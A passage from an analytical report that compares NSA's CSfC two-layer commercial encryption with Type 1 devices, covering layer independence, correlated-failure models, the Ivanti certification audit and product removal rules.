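The alternative is for one manufacturer to supply both layers and show NSA that they are sufficiently independent. It has to document the similarities and differences between the two products in four respects:

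- the cryptographic hardware
- the software code base, including the operating system
- the software libraries that do the cryptography
- the development teams.

The two code bases must be "significantly different", which NSA calls a fundamental requirement. The manufacturer must also document how it ensures that the supply-chain risk is no greater than with products from two different vendors. NSA reviews the documentation and decides whether it is good enough. It publishes no measure of "significantly", so much depends on its reviewers' judgement.

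NSA has approved several such pairs. According to an archived copy of NSA's *Components List* from December 2020, Cisco had approvals for mobile access and for links between sites, and Samsung had one for stored data. *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion* (Southworth, 2020) described an agency pairing a Cisco router with a Cisco firewall that has a different code base. Southworth was a product manager at Curtiss-Wright, whose networking equipment he was promoting.

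Today NSA names two pairs on the list. One combines the storage encryption built into Samsung phones with Samsung's separate file-encryption software. The other is Curtiss-Wright's DTS1 storage unit, which does one layer of encryption in hardware and the other in software. The Cisco approvals no longer appear, and NSA doesn't say why.

The exception that lets one manufacturer supply both layers is in one respect stricter than the usual two-manufacturer route. The single manufacturer has to compare its two products' libraries and development teams for NSA, while two manufacturers don't have to compare anything, even though both might have copied the same open-source library. A better rule would require the comparison in both cases. Rival companies might refuse to show each other their code, but each could show it to NSA, which already receives such information from single manufacturers.

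### Who answers for what

Under CSfC, NSA's Deputy National Manager would bear the risk of a weakness in the published Multi-Site design, and the agency's own authorizing official would bear the risk of a gray network connected to the wrong equipment. It is harder to say who accepts the risk of a flaw in a listed product. Suppose that the laboratory tested the Juniper gateway properly, the agency installed it properly, and someone then found a bug that lets an attacker take it over. Juniper has promised to fix the bug, and the agency has to install the fix. In its FAQ, NSA says that the authorizing official is responsible for complying with the package, which this official has done, so the risk of the bug seems to belong with the design and therefore with the Deputy National Manager. In the handbook, NSA says that by signing the registration form the official accepts "the risk of fielding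 a CSfC solution", which seems to include bugs. Perhaps NSA means that both share the risk, and an official might want to ask before signing.

The division also depends on everyone working for one government. NSA allows CSfC for exchanging classified data with foreign partners only if the United States owns and operates every component, including those at the partner's end. NSA says it is exploring an arrangement that would let the partner run its own side. Anyone can buy a commercial gateway, which gives CSfC an advantage over export-controlled Type 1 devices, but two governments can't yet share a CSfC approval.

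### The burden on agencies

A critic could say that CSfC shifts work from NSA to less qualified people. A Type 1 customer receives a device that NSA has already examined. A CSfC customer has to choose two products, assess their suppliers, build and test the system, write up the results, install patches, and renew its registration every year. If something goes wrong, NSA can point to a form on which the customer's own official confirmed that everything was in order.

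Type 1 customers also have plenty to do, from separating cables to keeping custody records. NSA could not take over all of a CSfC customer's work, because only the customer knows who has access to its gray network and whether its administrators are any good. The customer can act on these matters, so it makes sense to hold it responsible for them. NSA still offers a good deal of help, including the advance look at the papers and the classified risk assessment.

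But this help doesn't fully answer the objection. NSA's published registration procedure relies on documents and test results from the customer and includes no site visit by NSA staff. NSA mentions "periodic assessments" during a system's life but doesn't say who carries them out or what they involve. A careless agency can submit a tidy checklist for a badly configured gateway, and two well-tested products won't help much if the same administrator has misconfigured both.

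Trusted integrators could catch many of these mistakes, but NSA only recommends them. A large agency with experienced network engineers may not need one, but a small agency that has never built such a system is more likely to, and may be tempted to skip one to save money. NSA could require an integrator for an agency's first registration and drop the requirement once the agency had renewed without trouble. NSA presumably hasn't done this because it would slow some agencies down.

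## Do two commercial layers fail independently?

An agency can follow every rule in a capability package and still lose its data if the same weakness lets an attacker through both layers. Multiplying the two chances of failure is correct only if the layers fail independently. NSA says that vendor diversity "reduces the likelihood that a single vulnerability can be exploited to reveal protected information", but it doesn't claim full independence or publish an estimate of the reduction.

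People encrypt data twice to guard against a mathematical break of the cipher or a programming mistake in the product that runs it. CSfC's second layer is worth much more against programming mistakes.

### Two layers and a broken cipher

Two 256-bit keys are easier to guess than one 512-bit key because of the meet-in-the-middle attack. In *Bitblock Ciphers*, Pommerening traces the name to the cryptographers Merkle and Hellman in 1981 and notes that a form of the attack had already worked against rotor machines, an older kind of mechanical encryptor.

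Suppose an attacker knows one block of readable data and its doubly encrypted form, and each key is k bits long. The attacker then:

1. encrypts the readable block under every possible inner key and stores the 2^k results
2. decrypts the doubly encrypted block under every possible outer key, which gives another 2^k results
3. looks for a value that appears in both lists, because the correct keys must produce the same middle value from both directions.

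This takes about 2^(k+1) operations, whereas trying every pair of keys would take 2^(2k). Some wrong pairs match by chance. The old Data Encryption Standard (DES) has 56-bit keys and 64-bit blocks, so double DES has 2^112 pairs of keys but only 2^64 possible middle values, and about 2^48 wrong pairs survive. Testing them on another known block eliminates nearly all of them. Breaking double DES therefore takes about 2^57 operations, only twice as many as trying every DES key, plus an enormous amount of memory. Goldreich describes an algorithm he developed with Shimon Even for finding the key of a cascade (several ciphers in series), which trades memory against computing time.

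This method would take about 2^257 operations to break two layers of AES-256. Even 2^256 operations are infeasible, so the attack doesn't threaten CSfC, but the second layer adds almost nothing to the work needed to find the keys.

Double encryption does help against an attacker who can try only a small share of the keys. *Security Amplification by Composition* (Aiello, Bellare and colleagues, 1998) showed that a second layer roughly squares such an attacker's chance of success, assuming ideal ciphers, whose only weakness is that someone might guess the key. Someone who can try a thousandth of all the keys has one chance in a thousand against one layer and about one in a million against two. With 256-bit keys, a real attacker can try so few of them that both chances are practically zero.

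A second layer can weaken the encryption if the two keys are related. Maurer and Massey (1993), in *Cascade Ciphers*, give the example of a stream cipher, which adds a string of key-dependent bits to the data. Encrypting twice with the same key adds the same bits twice, which cancels them out and leaves the data unencrypted. CSfC avoids this because each pair of gateways agrees on its own key.

When the keys are independent, most people would expect a cascade of ciphers to be at least as hard to break as its strongest cipher, and Even and Goldreich published a proof of this. Suppose an attacker can break two ciphers in series and wants to break the outer one alone. They can add an inner cipher with a key they choose, break the pair, and use that key to convert the result into a break of the outer cipher. Breaking the pair therefore can't be easier than breaking the outer cipher, and the same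 argument applies to the inner one.

Maurer and Massey found a hidden assumption in this argument. It holds only if the attacker can't use any knowledge of what the readable data looks like, for instance that it is English text. Most successful attacks in history have used such knowledge. They constructed two tiny ciphers, each with a four-letter alphabet and two equally likely keys, to show how the argument fails:

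| Letter going in | Inner cipher, key 0 | Inner cipher, key 1 | Outer cipher, key 0 | Outer cipher, key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | C | D |
| B | D | D | D | C |
| C | A | B | A | A |
| D | B | A | B | B |

Suppose the sender only ever sends A or B. The outer cipher alone hides the message perfectly, because A and B are each equally likely to come out as C or D. The inner cipher alone gives no protection, because it always turns A into C and B into D. In series, the inner cipher turns A into C and the outer one turns C back into A, whatever the keys are. B comes back as B in the same way, so adding the inner cipher leaves the message unencrypted.

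They then proved a weaker result that holds for nearly any attack, which is that a cascade is at least as hard to break as the first cipher applied to the data. Giving the attacker every other key can't make the job harder. The attacker could then remove the other layers but would still have to break the first cipher, because the other keys are independent of its key and give no hint about it.

In a CSfC system the inner layer encrypts the data first, so adding the outer layer, however bad, doesn't make the traffic easier to decrypt than it would be with the inner layer alone. When the order of the ciphers makes no difference, as with stream ciphers, the traffic is also at least as hard to decrypt as it would be with the outer layer alone. Network encryptors commonly run AES in a way that makes it behave like a stream cipher, so this stronger guarantee should roughly carry over, although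 the theorem doesn't fit exactly because each gateway adds address labels and integrity checks. The four-letter example shows a limit on what can be proved, and AES shouldn't be expected to behave like it.

Maurer and Massey also recommended combining stream ciphers built on different design principles, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of the principles. CSfC doesn't do this. NSA specifies AES-256 for confidentiality in both layers, so a mathematical break of AES would open both. The layers may also share a key-exchange method, and a sufficiently large quantum computer would break every method that NSA lists (RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves). NSA invites customers whose intelligence data must stay secret for a long time to ask about adding symmetric keys, which the two ends share in advance instead of negotiating over the line. This makes sense because an enemy can record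 traffic now and decrypt it years later.

This weakness is not a strong reason to prefer Type 1 over CSfC, because many Type 1 devices run the same public algorithms. Only those that use Suite A would be unaffected if AES were broken.

### Two layers and a faulty product

A correct cipher doesn't protect data if the product uses it badly. A gateway might generate predictable keys, send packets unencrypted after a crash, or reveal part of its memory to anyone who sends it a malformed message. A second gateway with its own code and keys still protects the data if the first has any of these faults. For example, an attacker who predicts the outer gateway's keys still has to break the inner gateway's encryption.

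Let p₁ be the probability that an attacker can break the outer layer at some point during a period, say a year, and p₂ the same for the inner layer. The probability that the attacker can break both is

**P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))**

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if knowing that one layer has failed says nothing about the other. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, it is 1 when the layers always fail together. The square root is there because the correlation is the covariance of the two failures divided by their standard deviations, and an event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

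The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose each commercial layer has a 5% chance of failing in a year, and a single Type 1 device has a 0.5% chance. The Type 1 device is then ten times less likely to fail than either commercial layer alone.

| ρ | Chance that both layers fail | Chance that the inner layer fails if the outer one has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 5% |
| 0.053 | 0.0050 | 10% |
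| 0.1 | 0.00725 | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.01675 | 33.5% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 100% |

If the two commercial products fail independently, the chance that both fail is half the chance that the Type 1 device fails. If their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, which most statisticians would call weak, the chance that both fail is about 45% higher than the chance that the Type 1 device fails. The two options are equally likely to fail at about ρ = 0.053.

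The last column makes it easier to see why such a small correlation matters. The probability that both layers fail is p₁ times the chance that the inner layer fails when the outer one has. If the Type 1 device is r times less likely to fail than one commercial product, both layers are less likely to fail together than the device is to fail only when that conditional chance is below 1/r, or one in ten in the example. An agency therefore needs to know r and how often an attacker who has got through the outer gateway would also get through the inner one, but it doesn't need to estimate ρ.

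The answer depends heavily on r, which nobody outside government can estimate well. If the Type 1 device were only five times better than one commercial product, CSfC would keep its advantage until ρ reached about 0.16. If it were more than twenty times better, CSfC would be worse than the Type 1 device even if its two layers failed independently.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers have tested a similar independence assumption. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), N-version programming dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. With three versions, one team's mistake doesn't change the majority answer if the other two get that input right.

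John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption of independence in 1985 and 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes their experiment. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The researchers ran each version on a million automated tests and counted the inputs on which more than one version failed.

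The scale mattered because good programs rarely fail together. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, independence predicts that both will fail on one input in a million. A few thousand tests would almost never show such a failure, whether or not the versions fail independently. The 27 versions also formed 351 pairs, which gave the experiment many chances to find joint failures.

The program versions were individually very reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports substantially more joint failures than independence would predict. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, quotes the original conclusion that the data rule out the independence model at the 99% confidence level. Knight and Leveson limited that conclusion to the particular problem they had set.

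Brilliant and colleagues then examined the mistakes. Some programmers had made the same logical error. Others had made different errors that still caused failures on the same inputs. The second finding is worse for anyone relying on different code, because it means that programs can fail together even when their bugs are different.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment did cover only one problem and one specification, and products from professional companies with different methods might fail more independently, so the size of the effect may not carry over to gateways. Even so, independence isn't a safe default, and anyone who wants to multiply the two layers' failure probabilities still needs evidence that the layers fail independently.

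But two programs can fail together ten times more often than independence predicts and still fail together far less often than either fails alone, so the experiment is no evidence that a second version is useless. For CSfC, the experiment makes it likely that ρ is above zero but gives no indication of whether it is above 0.053.

### Why hard inputs defeat independent teams

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model of how teams that never talk to each other can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Suppose many teams could have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would get input x wrong. θ is near 0 for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

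Now choose two teams at random. On a given input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the programs will meet, the chance that one program fails is E[θ], and the chance that both fail is

**E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)**

The multiplication rule gives only the first term. The extra term, the variance of θ, is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is almost never true of a real problem. It can also be large. Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no team fails on them, and that half of all teams fail on the remaining 1%. A program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs written by separate teams would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. The actual figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher, because both programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

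Redundant hardware avoids this problem when its parts fail by wearing out. Two identical pumps wear out at different times, so a spare pump helps a great deal. A design mistake, however, is present from the day the product ships and causes a failure when an input triggers it. Eckhardt, Lee, Knight and others compare these two kinds of failure in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

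The model also gives some support to CSfC. If the two teams use different methods, each has its own difficulty function, and the extra term becomes the covariance of the two functions. That covariance can be close to zero or even negative if what one team finds hard the other finds easy. Buying from different companies isn't enough if both solve the same problem in the same way.

Some of NSA's packages let an agency use a different protocol in each layer, such as TLS inside IPsec. Each protocol has its own messages and special cases that are hard to handle, so two protocols should have fewer of these difficulties in common than two implementations of IPsec. But NSA also accepts IPsec in both layers. Agencies could probably reduce their shared risk at modest cost by choosing different protocols wherever a package allows it, and NSA could make that choice an objective requirement.

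Layers that use different protocols still share some difficulties. Gateways in both layers prove their identity with X.509 certificates, a standard format with complicated rules, so engineers at both companies have to write or reuse code that reads certificates from unverified senders.

### Attackers choose their inputs

Knight and Leveson's programs had to fail on the same input to defeat a majority vote. An attacker against CSfC can send one malformed message to the outer gateway and a different one to the inner gateway, so the two bugs can be unrelated. The attacker only needs to know a usable bug in each product at the same time.

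That removes some of the worry about hard inputs, but some attackers are also much better than others, and an agency doesn't choose which one it gets. Eckhardt and Lee's formula works here too if θ is the chance that a given attacker can break a randomly chosen commercial product. Suppose that in nine years out of ten an agency faces ordinary attackers with a 2% chance against any product, and that in the tenth it faces a major intelligence service with a 32% chance. Each product still fails in 5% of years on average. Both fail in about 1.06% of years, more than four times the 0.25% expected if they failed independently and about twice the Type 1 figure of 0.5%. The corresponding ρ is 0.17, though the two products share no code, supplier or staff.

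These numbers are also invented, but the pattern is realistic. CSfC protects classified information, so it attracts the attackers against whom the two products are most likely to fail together. A large intelligence service can keep a stock of unpublished flaws in popular commercial gateways and use it against every customer who bought them. It would gain less from studying a Type 1 device, which fewer customers own and which is harder to obtain. On the other hand, more friendly researchers examine the commercial products, and makers fix the flaws those researchers find.

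Successive attacks are also related because someone who has taken over the outer gateway can attack the inner one directly. The chance of breaking it from there may be higher than p₂, the chance for the inner layer alone. An agency can reduce the added risk by having the gray network accept only the few kinds of message that the gateways need.

### Parts that rival products share

Products from two different companies can also share a flaw. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL that let an outsider read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its private keys. Cisco and Juniper both announced that some of their products contained it. An agency using one product from each company might have had the flaw in both layers, depending on the models and which functions it had enabled.

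Processors can be a shared weakness too. The Spectre attacks, published in January 2018, let one program infer another program's data from the way a processor guesses its next steps. They worked on chips from several rival manufacturers because all of them used this kind of guessing to make their chips faster. Spectre matters less for a gateway that runs only its maker's software than for a server that many customers share, because the attacker first has to run a program on the machine.

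Heartbleed and Spectre show that competing manufacturers can share flaws, but two famous cases aren't enough to establish how often they do. NSA's usual rule that the two layers come from different manufacturers doesn't help answer that question, because it doesn't require manufacturers to declare shared libraries.

Two gateways in one system may also share flaws if both were tested against the same protection profile. Passing the tests makes the flaws they look for less likely, but both products can still have flaws that the profile doesn't cover. Tests from two different profiles, such as those for a VPN gateway and a MACsec device, would at least miss somewhat different flaws.

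AI may soon make the two layers more likely to share flaws. The Shape of Code reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with producing many versions from one specification. If one model writes both versions, they will probably have more in common than versions written by two people working separately, because both come from the same training data. The same could happen by accident if engineers at two rival manufacturers rely on the same coding assistant.

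Model-generated versions could still be useful for research. Knight and Leveson needed 27 programmers to write their 27 versions, but someone could now generate hundreds of versions of a certificate reader with several models, run them all on the same inputs, and estimate θ for each input directly. The results would show which parts of a specification repeatedly cause mistakes, and NSA could add tests for those parts to the protection profile. The results would not give the correlation between failures in two commercial gateways, because people wrote those gateways over many years by other means.

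### Causes outside the products

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw or event defeats two supposedly independent layers at once. Several common causes lie outside the products. For example, the same agency ends up handling both products, even if they have nothing else in common.

| What the layers share | How it can open both | Does a Type 1 customer face it too? |
|---|---|---|
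| One administrator | A careless person misconfigures both gateways, or a disloyal one opens both | Yes |
| One certificate authority, the service that issues the gateways' identity certificates | A thief with its signing key can impersonate either gateway in either tunnel | Only if the device relies on such a service; NSA supplies the keys for some devices |
| One hosting site | An intruder in the equipment room can reach both gateways and the red network behind them | Yes |
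| One update process | An intruder on the server that distributes patches can send altered software to both | Yes, if the device takes its updates in a similar way |

To use a stolen signing key, a thief has to intercept the connection between the two offices and pose as each gateway to the other while they set up new tunnels. This is harder than listening and leaves more traces. The key doesn't let the thief decrypt old recordings. An agency can block this attack by using separate certificate authorities for the inner and outer tunnels.

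Separate administrators for the two layers would deal with much of the personnel risk but would require more staff. The update process is harder to separate. NSA leaves patching procedures largely to local policy, but it requires agencies to test critical patches and apply them to all components. That is good practice, but the same small team will often test and apply the patches for both gateways. NSA also warns that a supply-chain attack can happen during shipping, storage or disposal, and an agency may well ship and store the two products together.

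Larger CSfC systems are moving towards more sharing. NSA allows an Enterprise Gray network, in which one authorizing official can combine several capability packages and manage them centrally or remotely. It has also described a Global Gray network, in which one organisation, such as the Defense Information Systems Agency, would run a gray network as a service for many agencies. A central team of specialists will probably make fewer mistakes than dozens of small offices, but each of its mistakes could affect all of them.

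Some of these causes should not count against CSfC. A spy in the equipment room can copy readable data from the red network whether it is protected by one Type 1 device or two commercial ones. An event that is equally likely to defeat either model adds about the same risk to both, so it hardly changes the comparison. The events that matter to the choice are those that would defeat both commercial products but not a Type 1 device, such as a bug in a popular library.

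Even rare events of this kind matter. Suppose again that each commercial layer has a 5% chance of failing each year, but that part of the 5% comes from a shared event that opens both layers, and that the layers are otherwise independent. If the shared event has a 0.28% chance of happening each year, or about one in 360, the two layers together are no better than the Type 1 device at 0.5%. One library bug on the scale of Heartbleed every few centuries would be enough, provided that it always hit both layers and that an attacker used it in time.

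### What it would take to measure ρ

Counts of shared flaws are the easiest data to collect, because public databases of software vulnerabilities list the products that each flaw affects. For every pair of products that an agency may combine under a package, a researcher could count the serious flaws that affected both. The count would be too low where a company hadn't disclosed which libraries it used, and it would miss flaws that attackers had kept secret. It also wouldn't measure the risk from attackers who hold a separate bug for each product. Even so, it would be a better basis for judging independence than the fact that two products have different manufacturers.

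Incident records would give a more direct measure. For each registered CSfC system in which one layer turned out to be open to attack, someone would record whether the other layer was open at the same time. In the example, the inner layer should be open in about 5% of such cases if the layers are independent, and in 14.5% if ρ is 0.1. A hundred cases would be just enough to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. But at a 5% failure rate, collecting a hundred cases in which a particular layer has failed takes about 2,000 system-years.

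Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center were much more pessimistic about software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures when the required failure rate is extremely low, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted. Experiments fall short largely because running enough tests to see such rare failures would take too long. Testing independence is easier for CSfC if the true failure rates are anywhere near the illustrative ones, but just as hard if the products are much more reliable than that.

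NSA could get an answer sooner by giving several skilled teams the same time and budget to attack randomly chosen pairs of listed products, and recording how often a team that breaks the outer layer also breaks the inner one. This would capture the effect of attacker skill, which counts of shared flaws leave out. The result would depend on how closely the teams resembled a foreign intelligence service, which NSA is best placed to judge.

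Cleared officials may already have a reasonable idea of how often both layers have been vulnerable at the same time. NSA has registration records showing which components agencies use and where, and a procedure for handling security incidents. It also issues risk notifications when it finds problems in CSfC products, and keeps its risk assessments on classified networks. The public has the vulnerability databases and the list of approved products, but NSA has not published an estimate of ρ or a failure rate for Type 1 devices to compare it with.

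## How each model handles flaws, patches and new algorithms

An encryptor may stay in service for a decade or more, while attackers keep learning. Approval covers only what the evaluators knew at the time, so someone has to notice and fix new flaws afterwards, and withdraw the product from use if a fix doesn't work. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) is the best public evidence of how well the commercial model does this, and its findings are unfavorable.

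### The Ivanti certificates

The Defense Department's Inspector General audited how the department had dealt with flaws in two products from the software company Ivanti. Connect Secure is a VPN for remote users, and Policy Secure controls which users and devices may join a network. The auditors noticed that NIAP, which NSA runs, had certified both products six weeks after Ivanti announced serious flaws in them.

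| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 October 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for known flaws |
| 15 December 2023 | The laboratory finishes its evaluation reports |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two previously unknown flaws, one of them critical |
| 19 January 2024 | CISA, the agency that protects civilian federal networks, orders those agencies to act immediately |
| 29 January 2024 | NSA issues its own emergency directive |
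| 6 February 2024 | The laboratory searches again and partly retests the patched products |
| 8 February 2024 | Ivanti discloses a fifth flaw and starts replacing its earlier patches |
| 23 February 2024 | NIAP certifies both products |
| 14 May 2024 | The auditors tell NIAP about the problem |
| 27 June 2025 | NIAP certifies newer versions of both products |
| 30 July 2025 | The products are still on NIAP's list |

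NIAP responded to the first flaws by alerting the laboratory, which did some retesting. NIAP officials told the auditors that they hadn't heard of the fifth flaw or the replacement patches. The gap was two weeks, and any process with a final signature will have some such gap.

NIAP has less excuse for overlooking NSA's own directive. Its rules already barred it from certifying products that a directive prohibits on national security systems. NSA officials said that NIAP staff could read all of NSA's directives, but nobody had to check them before issuing a certificate. NIAP therefore certified products less than a month after another part of NSA had issued an emergency directive about them.

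The laboratory had also never tested the VPN. Ivanti chose to have Connect Secure evaluated as a general network device, and Intertek Acumen Security's *Ivanti Connect Secure 22.2 Security Target* (2023), which defined what the laboratory would examine, excluded the VPN function. This was unusual, because more than 97% of the VPNs on NIAP's list had passed a VPN profile as well as at least one other. But NIAP's list didn't show the difference clearly, so a buyer could easily have assumed that the certificate covered the VPN function.

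After more than a year, NIAP still hadn't removed the products, and NSA officials said it had no policy for doing so. The auditors pointed to NIAP's procedures manual, under which the director withdraws a certificate once evidence conclusively shows that a product no longer meets its criteria.

The auditors made six recommendations. The Acting NSA Cybersecurity Director, who replied for NIAP, agreed with all of them.

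| Recommendation | NSA's reply | Status in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flaws disclosed since the laboratory's last search, and retest if there are any | Will do so by 30 September 2025 | Open |
| Check whether a law or directive prohibits the product | Will do so immediately | Open |
| Show on the list which features the laboratory tested and which it didn't | Will do so by February 2026 | Open |
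| Remove both Ivanti products immediately | Has removed them | Unresolved |
| Create a way to suspend or remove products quickly | Changed the policy in July 2025 | Closed |
| Publish each removal and the reason for it | Will do so by 31 August 2025 | Open |

The fourth recommendation is unresolved because the auditors found that NIAP had removed the versions certified in 2024 but not the ones it certified in June 2025, more than a year after their warning. As of August 2025, NSA hadn't withdrawn its directive.

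NIAP had already changed some rules during the audit. Manufacturers must now choose a profile that covers the product's main function, and laboratories must search CISA's website for signs that attackers are using a flaw. Both changes would have helped in this case.

The public version of the advisory redacts what NSA's directive ordered. In an unredacted passage, the auditors describe a directive that makes agencies "immediately and indefinitely disconnect" a product, so NSA's directive probably ordered something similar. The advisory doesn't reveal whether anyone broke into a national security system through these products. It does report that attackers used the Ivanti flaws to compromise two systems at CISA, which had told others to fix those flaws.

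### Whether CSfC used these products

A product on NIAP's list isn't automatically a CSfC component, and nothing in NSA's own lists suggests that the Ivanti products were ever approved. The only entry with Ivanti's name in NSA's *Archived Components List*, which records removals up to June 2026, is MobileIron, a phone management system that NSA removed in August 2024 and that isn't one of the two products in the advisory. A copy of NSA's components list with certificates up to September 2024 contains no Ivanti products, but it is too old to show whether NSA approved the versions that NIAP certified in June 2025.

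Connect Secure 22.2 couldn't have qualified as a CSfC VPN gateway anyway, because no laboratory had tested it as one. So CSfC's extra requirements offer some protection against this kind of mistake. But NSA has listed products that do a similar job, including SonicWall's remote-access appliances, which were on the list until October 2023 in the category for TLS-protected servers.

The Ivanti case is therefore evidence about NIAP's certificate, which every CSfC component needs, and not an example of CSfC failing. NSA says it weighs any relevant information before listing a product, but it doesn't mention a new search for flaws. If NIAP's certificate is already out of date when issued, NSA's reviewers may not notice.

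### How a component leaves CSfC

The manufacturer of a listed product has promised NSA to fix its flaws, but the laboratory tested a particular version, and each patch changes the product slightly. An agency that installs a patch may be running code that the laboratory has not seen, though this is nearly always better than leaving a known flaw in place. As patches accumulate, the certificate describes the product in use less accurately.

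NIAP limits this drift by letting certificates expire. According to Dunker and Green, in *CSfC Overview*, they last two years, plus a third if the manufacturer goes through a maintenance procedure. NSA's two lists show how closely removals to the CSfC archive follow this timetable:

| Product | Certified | Archived | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Firepower 1000 and 2100 gateways | 31 January 2023 | 3 February 2025 | 2 years, 3 days |
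| Forcepoint firewall | 24 April 2023 | 2 May 2025 | 2 years, 8 days |
| Apriva MESA VPN | 31 July 2023 | 4 August 2025 | 2 years, 4 days |
| Samsung phones on Android 14 (spring) | 6 May 2024 | 11 June 2026 | 2 years, 5 weeks |
| Galleon storage encryptor (hardware layer) | 28 July 2022 | 4 August 2025 | 3 years, 7 days |
| Curtiss-Wright DTS1 (hardware layer) | 4 April 2023 | 8 April 2026 | 3 years, 4 days |

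NSA seems to have removed all six because their certificates had expired. But the archive has no column for the reason, so a product removed for a dangerous flaw would look the same as one with an expired certificate. NSA warns affected customers through its risk notifications, but others can only guess why a product was removed. NIAP has promised to publish reasons for its own removals, and NSA could easily do the same in the archive.

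The Curtiss-Wright unit also shows a drawback of buying both layers from one company. Its software and hardware layers were archived on the same day, so an agency using the pair has to replace both at once.

NSA has published two different rules about how long an agency may keep an archived product. Under NSA's FAQ, agencies must replace the product when they renew their registration, normally within a year. At the top of the archive, NSA gives them two years from the date of removal. NSA presumably wants agencies to obey whichever deadline comes first, but it doesn't say so. The removal dates aren't always clear either, as DataSoft's VPN client for Android appears in the archive three times, with dates in September 2025, December 2025 and January 2026. NSA warns that it is still updating both lists and asks customers to confirm their choices by email.

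### Type 1 certificates have no end date

A Type 1 certificate doesn't expire. Curtiss-Wright calls the certification period "virtually unlimited" and says a device needs recertification only if someone discovers a vulnerability. The company presents this as an advantage, and for customers it often is. An aircraft may fly for thirty years, and removing its storage encryptor every three years would be expensive and inconvenient.

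Changing the device is slow. Any modification needs new engineering work, which the customer has to pay for and which carries the usual technical and schedule risks. Curtiss-Wright doesn't say how much of the evaluation NSA repeats after a change. Some re-examination seems certain, because NSA would have little reason to evaluate a device for 18 months and then let the manufacturer alter its security functions unchecked. A small fix may therefore take much longer to reach users than a commercial patch, although the device should also need far fewer fixes.

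NSA has better tools for getting a bad device out of use under Type 1 than under CSfC. It can trace controlled devices through their custodians and withhold the keys that some of them need. Under CSfC, an archived Cisco gateway keeps working until the agency using it disconnects it.

But somebody has to decide to use these tools. A CSfC product drops off NIAP's list when its term ends unless NIAP acts to keep it there. A Type 1 certificate lasts until NSA acts to end it, so an old device stays in service if nobody looks at it.

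Type 1 equipment can stay in service for decades. The VINSON family of voice encryptors dates from the 1970s, and the US military was still replacing it in the 2010s. The devices were designed to resist the attackers of the 1970s, though their long service doesn't prove that they were insecure.

### The public record of failures

Both models have had failures that outsiders know about, though the two records are very different.

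In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of some of its gateways. The code could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic, and the affected releases went back to 2012. According to NSA's archive, three families of Juniper gateways running ScreenOS 6.3 were on the CSfC list until 30 September 2014. The archive doesn't record the exact release, so the approved one may not have contained the code. Even if it did, an attacker would still have had to break the other layer of encryption.

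A more recent case shows why the two archive rules matter. In September 2025, Cisco announced that attackers had taken over some of its ASA 5500-X firewalls running software versions 9.12 and 9.14. It had been investigating the attacks since May. NSA had listed several of these models with version 9.12 as VPN gateways until 26 July 2023, so the two-year rule would have let an agency keep them until 26 July 2025, after Cisco's investigation began. The attacks used a web-based remote-access feature that a CSfC gateway may well have had switched off. Still, the archive should prevent agencies from using models that attackers are exploiting, and the one-year rule would have done so here.

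The best-known failure on the Type 1 side happened before the term existed. In January 1968, North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American spy ship, with several encryption machines on board. The United States kept using machines of the same types, presumably because a captured machine is of little use without its keys. But a US Navy officer named John Walker had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union a few months earlier, and he continued until the FBI arrested him in 1985. Evaluators can't prevent someone from selling keys by examining the device. A second encryptor wouldn't have helped if Walker had also had access to its keys.

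Outsiders have occasionally been able to test NSA's designs. In the early 1990s, NSA designed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but attached a field that let the government recover the key. It was meant for unclassified calls, so it wasn't a Type 1 product. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could forge the field. The receiving chip checked it with a 16-bit checksum, so a random forgery had one chance in 65,536 of passing, and a computer could keep trying until one did. The forger could then use NSA's cipher without giving the government access. This flaw is particularly relevant to AI chips because it let the device's owner cheat.

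The known cases don't show that Type 1 devices fail less often, because NSA could tell the manufacturer and users about a flaw without anyone else hearing of it. The public learned of the Ivanti flaws because Ivanti and CISA announced them, and of NIAP's mistakes because its list is public and an auditor wrote an unclassified report. It knows about Walker because of a criminal case and about the Pueblo because North Korea put the ship on display. There may be few other failures or a great many.

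Keeping a flaw secret makes sense until every unit is fixed, but old flaws in retired devices are much less sensitive. NSA could publish a yearly count of the Type 1 devices it has recalled or restricted, without naming them, so that outsiders could compare it with the commercial record.

### New algorithms under one deadline

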